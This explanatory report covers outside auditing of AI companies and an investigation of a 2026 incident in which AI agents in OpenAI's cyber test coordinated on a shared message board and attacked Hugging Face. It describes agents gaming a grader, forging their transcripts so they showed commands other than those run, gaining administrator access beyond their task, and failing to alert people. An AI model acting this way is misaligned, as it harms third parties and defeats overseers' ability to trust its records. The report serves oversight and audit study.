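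The comparison with banks fails on the same point. A government supervisor's powers come from law, so a bank that dislikes the findings can't remove the supervisor. An embedded evaluator with revocable access has permission to publish, but the company can end the arrangement. Such access can still be valuable because revoking it would attract attention, but this depends on the company continuing to care about its reputation.

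*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that METR has not meant to claim that it has audited anything or that it provides meaningful oversight. Some of the confusion about its role comes from other people, who call any outside evaluation an audit.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification. The top two are not yet feasible, so METR's work at Anthropic belongs at one of the lower two. METR relied on records and interviews that Anthropic supplied, so it could find mistakes and overconfident claims but could not have ruled out deliberate concealment.

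### How much evidence to publish

Outside investigators can get more access to a company without the public getting more information to judge. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argued that it was too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims. In her view, most of the companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. She wanted outside investigators to work more like scientists by forming hypotheses, finding evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

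The dispute over the August report supports part of her argument. METR could challenge the claim "not yet by a factor of 2" because it contained a number. A statement that the risk was low would have been much harder to challenge, because two people can agree that a risk is "low" when one means one in a thousand and the other means one in a million.

Cotra gives three reasons to publish the evidence as well as the verdict. Competing companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, since sharing them privately is socially and legally difficult. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the debate. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

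She accepted that companies would need some redactions. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after her essay, met her standard only in part. Readers can examine the benchmark analysis and argue with its assumptions, but for the evidence METR found most informative, they have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

Several measures could reduce this reliance without giving competitors everything. A second assessor, such as a government institute, could read the full version and report whether it agreed. The company could publish rounded figures, or release the redacted passages after a fixed delay, when they would be less useful to rivals. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress could subpoena Anthropic for the information, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea.

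### What the law requires

Most outside assessment is still voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring it. Companies can choose to sign the code as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models for severe risks, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. This requirement covers tests of models, so it would not by itself lead to a study of a whole company like METR's.

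California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The redaction rules apply to the developer's own documents, but an assessor could ask for the same terms in a contract. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

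AI companies have also made pledges that go beyond these laws. Those that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge lets the company choose the assessor and negotiate the terms.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI generally. A law could make evaluators' access permanent and apply the same rules to every company, so that the most open developer would not be the only one to expose its problems. But if the law let companies alone decide what to redact, readers would face the same difficulty as with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

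By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is closest to Amodei's first step, but it would answer Gyges's objection about authority because the evaluators inside the companies would work for the government. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

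## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders study how its agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's company assessments cover what could go wrong, whereas this investigation covered an incident that had already happened.

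The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a specified flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Some tasks had no solution, and agents working on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in shared software, which became their message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

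Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

### Three investigators, six days

OpenAI planned a single two-day visit at the end of July, then invited the team back twice in August, for six days on site in all. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
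- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the design of the test contributed, which OpenAI asked the team to add

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate, and how well OpenAI had responded.

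The team worked mainly from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model, because OpenAI had closed off access to it, and they had to ask OpenAI for any data they wanted from its systems.

### Finding out what was missing

At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much these covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the activity.

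It then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity, though with a sample of 100, the true figure could be about 95%. Parts of many transcripts were still missing.

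The team could make this check because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. Someone with only the first 285 transcripts could have studied them closely without learning that most of the attack was missing. The wider set also changed the findings, because the team discovered only on its third visit that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

### Falsified records

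Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But their reasoning showed that they expected a grading model to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, although OpenAI's grader did no such check. Because they expected this, agents spent days finding ways to falsify their transcripts, and eventually could make a transcript show one command when the computer had run another.

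Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious trials. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The true number is probably higher, because the search missed falsification by the agent that had started the board.

To check for falsified transcripts, the investigators read the agents' reasoning, where the agents described the tampering openly and which they showed little interest in altering. They looked for preparations for tampering, which stayed visible in the transcript even when the later commands were false. They also searched for agents deleting or editing messages on the board and found attempts but no successes. They argued that large-scale falsification would probably have left some cases of middling severity, and they found none. That argument is reasonable if the agents'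 methods improved gradually, but a search is most likely to miss the best forgeries, and the team said it could not rule them out.

Agents could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrator access to the system that held it a day earlier. The investigators thought this was unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it. But the transcripts stopped on 13 July, so the team could not check the days when tampering would have been easiest. An auditor of agents should ask for at least one record that the agents cannot reach, such as network logs on a separate machine, and check a sample of the agents' reported actions against it.

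### Using AI agents to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 150 hours to read a 3-million-token transcript, and about a century of full-time work to read 1,300 of them. The team delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) called it a paradox that investigating powerful AI may require relying on it.

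The analysis agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages, some of which nobody had time to read. The agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

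GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed any. A future team could mix in transcripts that people have already read closely and count what the analysis agents miss. The team could also repeat part of the work with another developer's model, although the company would have to let that model process its confidential records.

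### How OpenAI's own report compares

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August. Both reports attribute most of the activity to the research model and say that unsolvable tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. Both also found little sign of agents trying to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because OpenAI gave the outside team its records and drew on the team's work in its own report.

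| | Outside report | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents were after | mainly information about the grader | mainly solutions to the tasks |
| Falsified transcripts | at least 96 | no observed attempt affected the logs its graders or monitors see |
| How agents divided up work and took risks for each other | in detail | briefly |
| Agents that considered telling a person | three to six | no figure |
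| Warning signs in May | out of scope | described |
| Causes in training | out of scope | described |
| Planned changes | out of scope | described |

The accounts of motive differ in emphasis. Wijk and colleagues used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labelled the grader as the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. The team did not check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, hiding the solutions better would remove only some of the agents' reasons to attack.

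The statements about falsified records are harder to reconcile. The investigators found altered output in transcripts that OpenAI gave them, and guessed that a grading model would have used the same kind of transcript. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither report resolves the conflict. An auditor would need to ask exactly which logs the monitors read.

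Only OpenAI's report shows that there were warnings as early as May. Agents had built an earlier message board during training that month, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using such a board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared software. OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

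OpenAI also searched its training records and found that some tasks had rewarded models for cheating or for using tools they were not supposed to use, and that such behaviour had increased over training. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The outside team had no mandate to test that claim or to ask why staff let the June run continue. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), criticised OpenAI's report for its lack of self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. OpenAI did concede that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

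### No agent told a person

The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to join because it judged the activity malicious, so ignorance does not explain the lack of alerts. According to the analysis agents, some of those that considered an alert decided that reporting was not their job, while others saw no way to do it, including one that reasoned, "We can notify? No user".

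Some agents raised their concerns on the message board instead. One asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied. The agents could defer to an objection, but most of the agents they consulted were taking part in the attack.

Six agents out of 1,300 is less than 0.5%, but this doesn't show how often agents would report a problem if they had an easy way to do so. To test this, auditors could let an agent come across planted evidence that other agents are breaking into a system, and randomly vary whether the agent has a working way to contact a person, whether its instructions mention reporting, and whether the other agents seem to approve of the break-in. Some trials should contain activity that looks suspicious but is authorised, so that auditors can also count false alarms.

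The test should include the person who receives the report. The June alert reached OpenAI's staff, who identified the run and let it continue. Auditors could send the agents' reports to the real on-call team mixed in with its usual alerts and measure how often staff understand what is happening and stop the run.

### How independent the investigation was

OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions with the investigators, and supplied the records and the model used to read them. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

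Under these terms, the investigation was not independent in the sense an auditor would normally mean, because its subject decided which parts of its own conduct the investigators could examine. The team also worried that a report companies disliked might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It said this concern had affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. It said OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report noted it.

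In September, US Senator Josh Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The same month, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI about restrictions on the independent investigators, TechSpot reported.

The investigation is more credible because the team asked for better records, got them, and disclosed how incomplete the first set had been. Its findings also conflict with OpenAI's on a point that matters to the company. Platformer noted that nobody had required OpenAI to make this much detail public. The report is good evidence of what the agents did over about a week in July, but it contains very little about whether OpenAI managed them responsibly.

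### What changed afterwards

On 28 July, the day before the terms were agreed with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. METR wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigations would look for root causes, including whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access this would need, and the OpenAI investigation included only some of it.

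| Access METR wants | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | nearly complete for the agreed period, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | none |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what changes | none |

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. In August it announced funding commitments of around $71 million, partly for work on incidents.

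OpenAI also changed its procedures and now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of training and was keeping its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI said the measures were both a response to the breach and part of a broader tightening of standards.

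Outside testers also face new rules. OpenAI disclosed that two of its testing partners had separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cyber tests. According to Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents*, the company is revising its rules for high-risk tests, including their scope, isolation, login details, monitoring, when to stop and how to raise an alarm. Before measuring anything, an auditor running a dangerous test therefore needs to contain it and know who can stop it. Hawley's Senate inquiry sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident and its response, with answers due by 1 October.

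### What one incident can prove

The attack proves that hundreds of agents can coordinate, without permission, to break into another company's systems. It does not show how often this happens. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be 2.3% of them, but that would be a poor estimate of the risk from any one agent. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began to grow rapidly soon joined it. The 700 attackers are therefore closer to a single event than to 700 separate failures, and repeating the same test might produce no attack or a larger one.

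The investigators had transcripts only from agents that had used the board, so they could not tell what kept the others away. OpenAI, which had wider records, found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This supports the view that impossible tasks drove the cheating, though OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board.

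METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments. These incidents make it unlikely that the July attack was an isolated event, but to calculate how often such incidents occur, companies would also need to count the runs without incidents.
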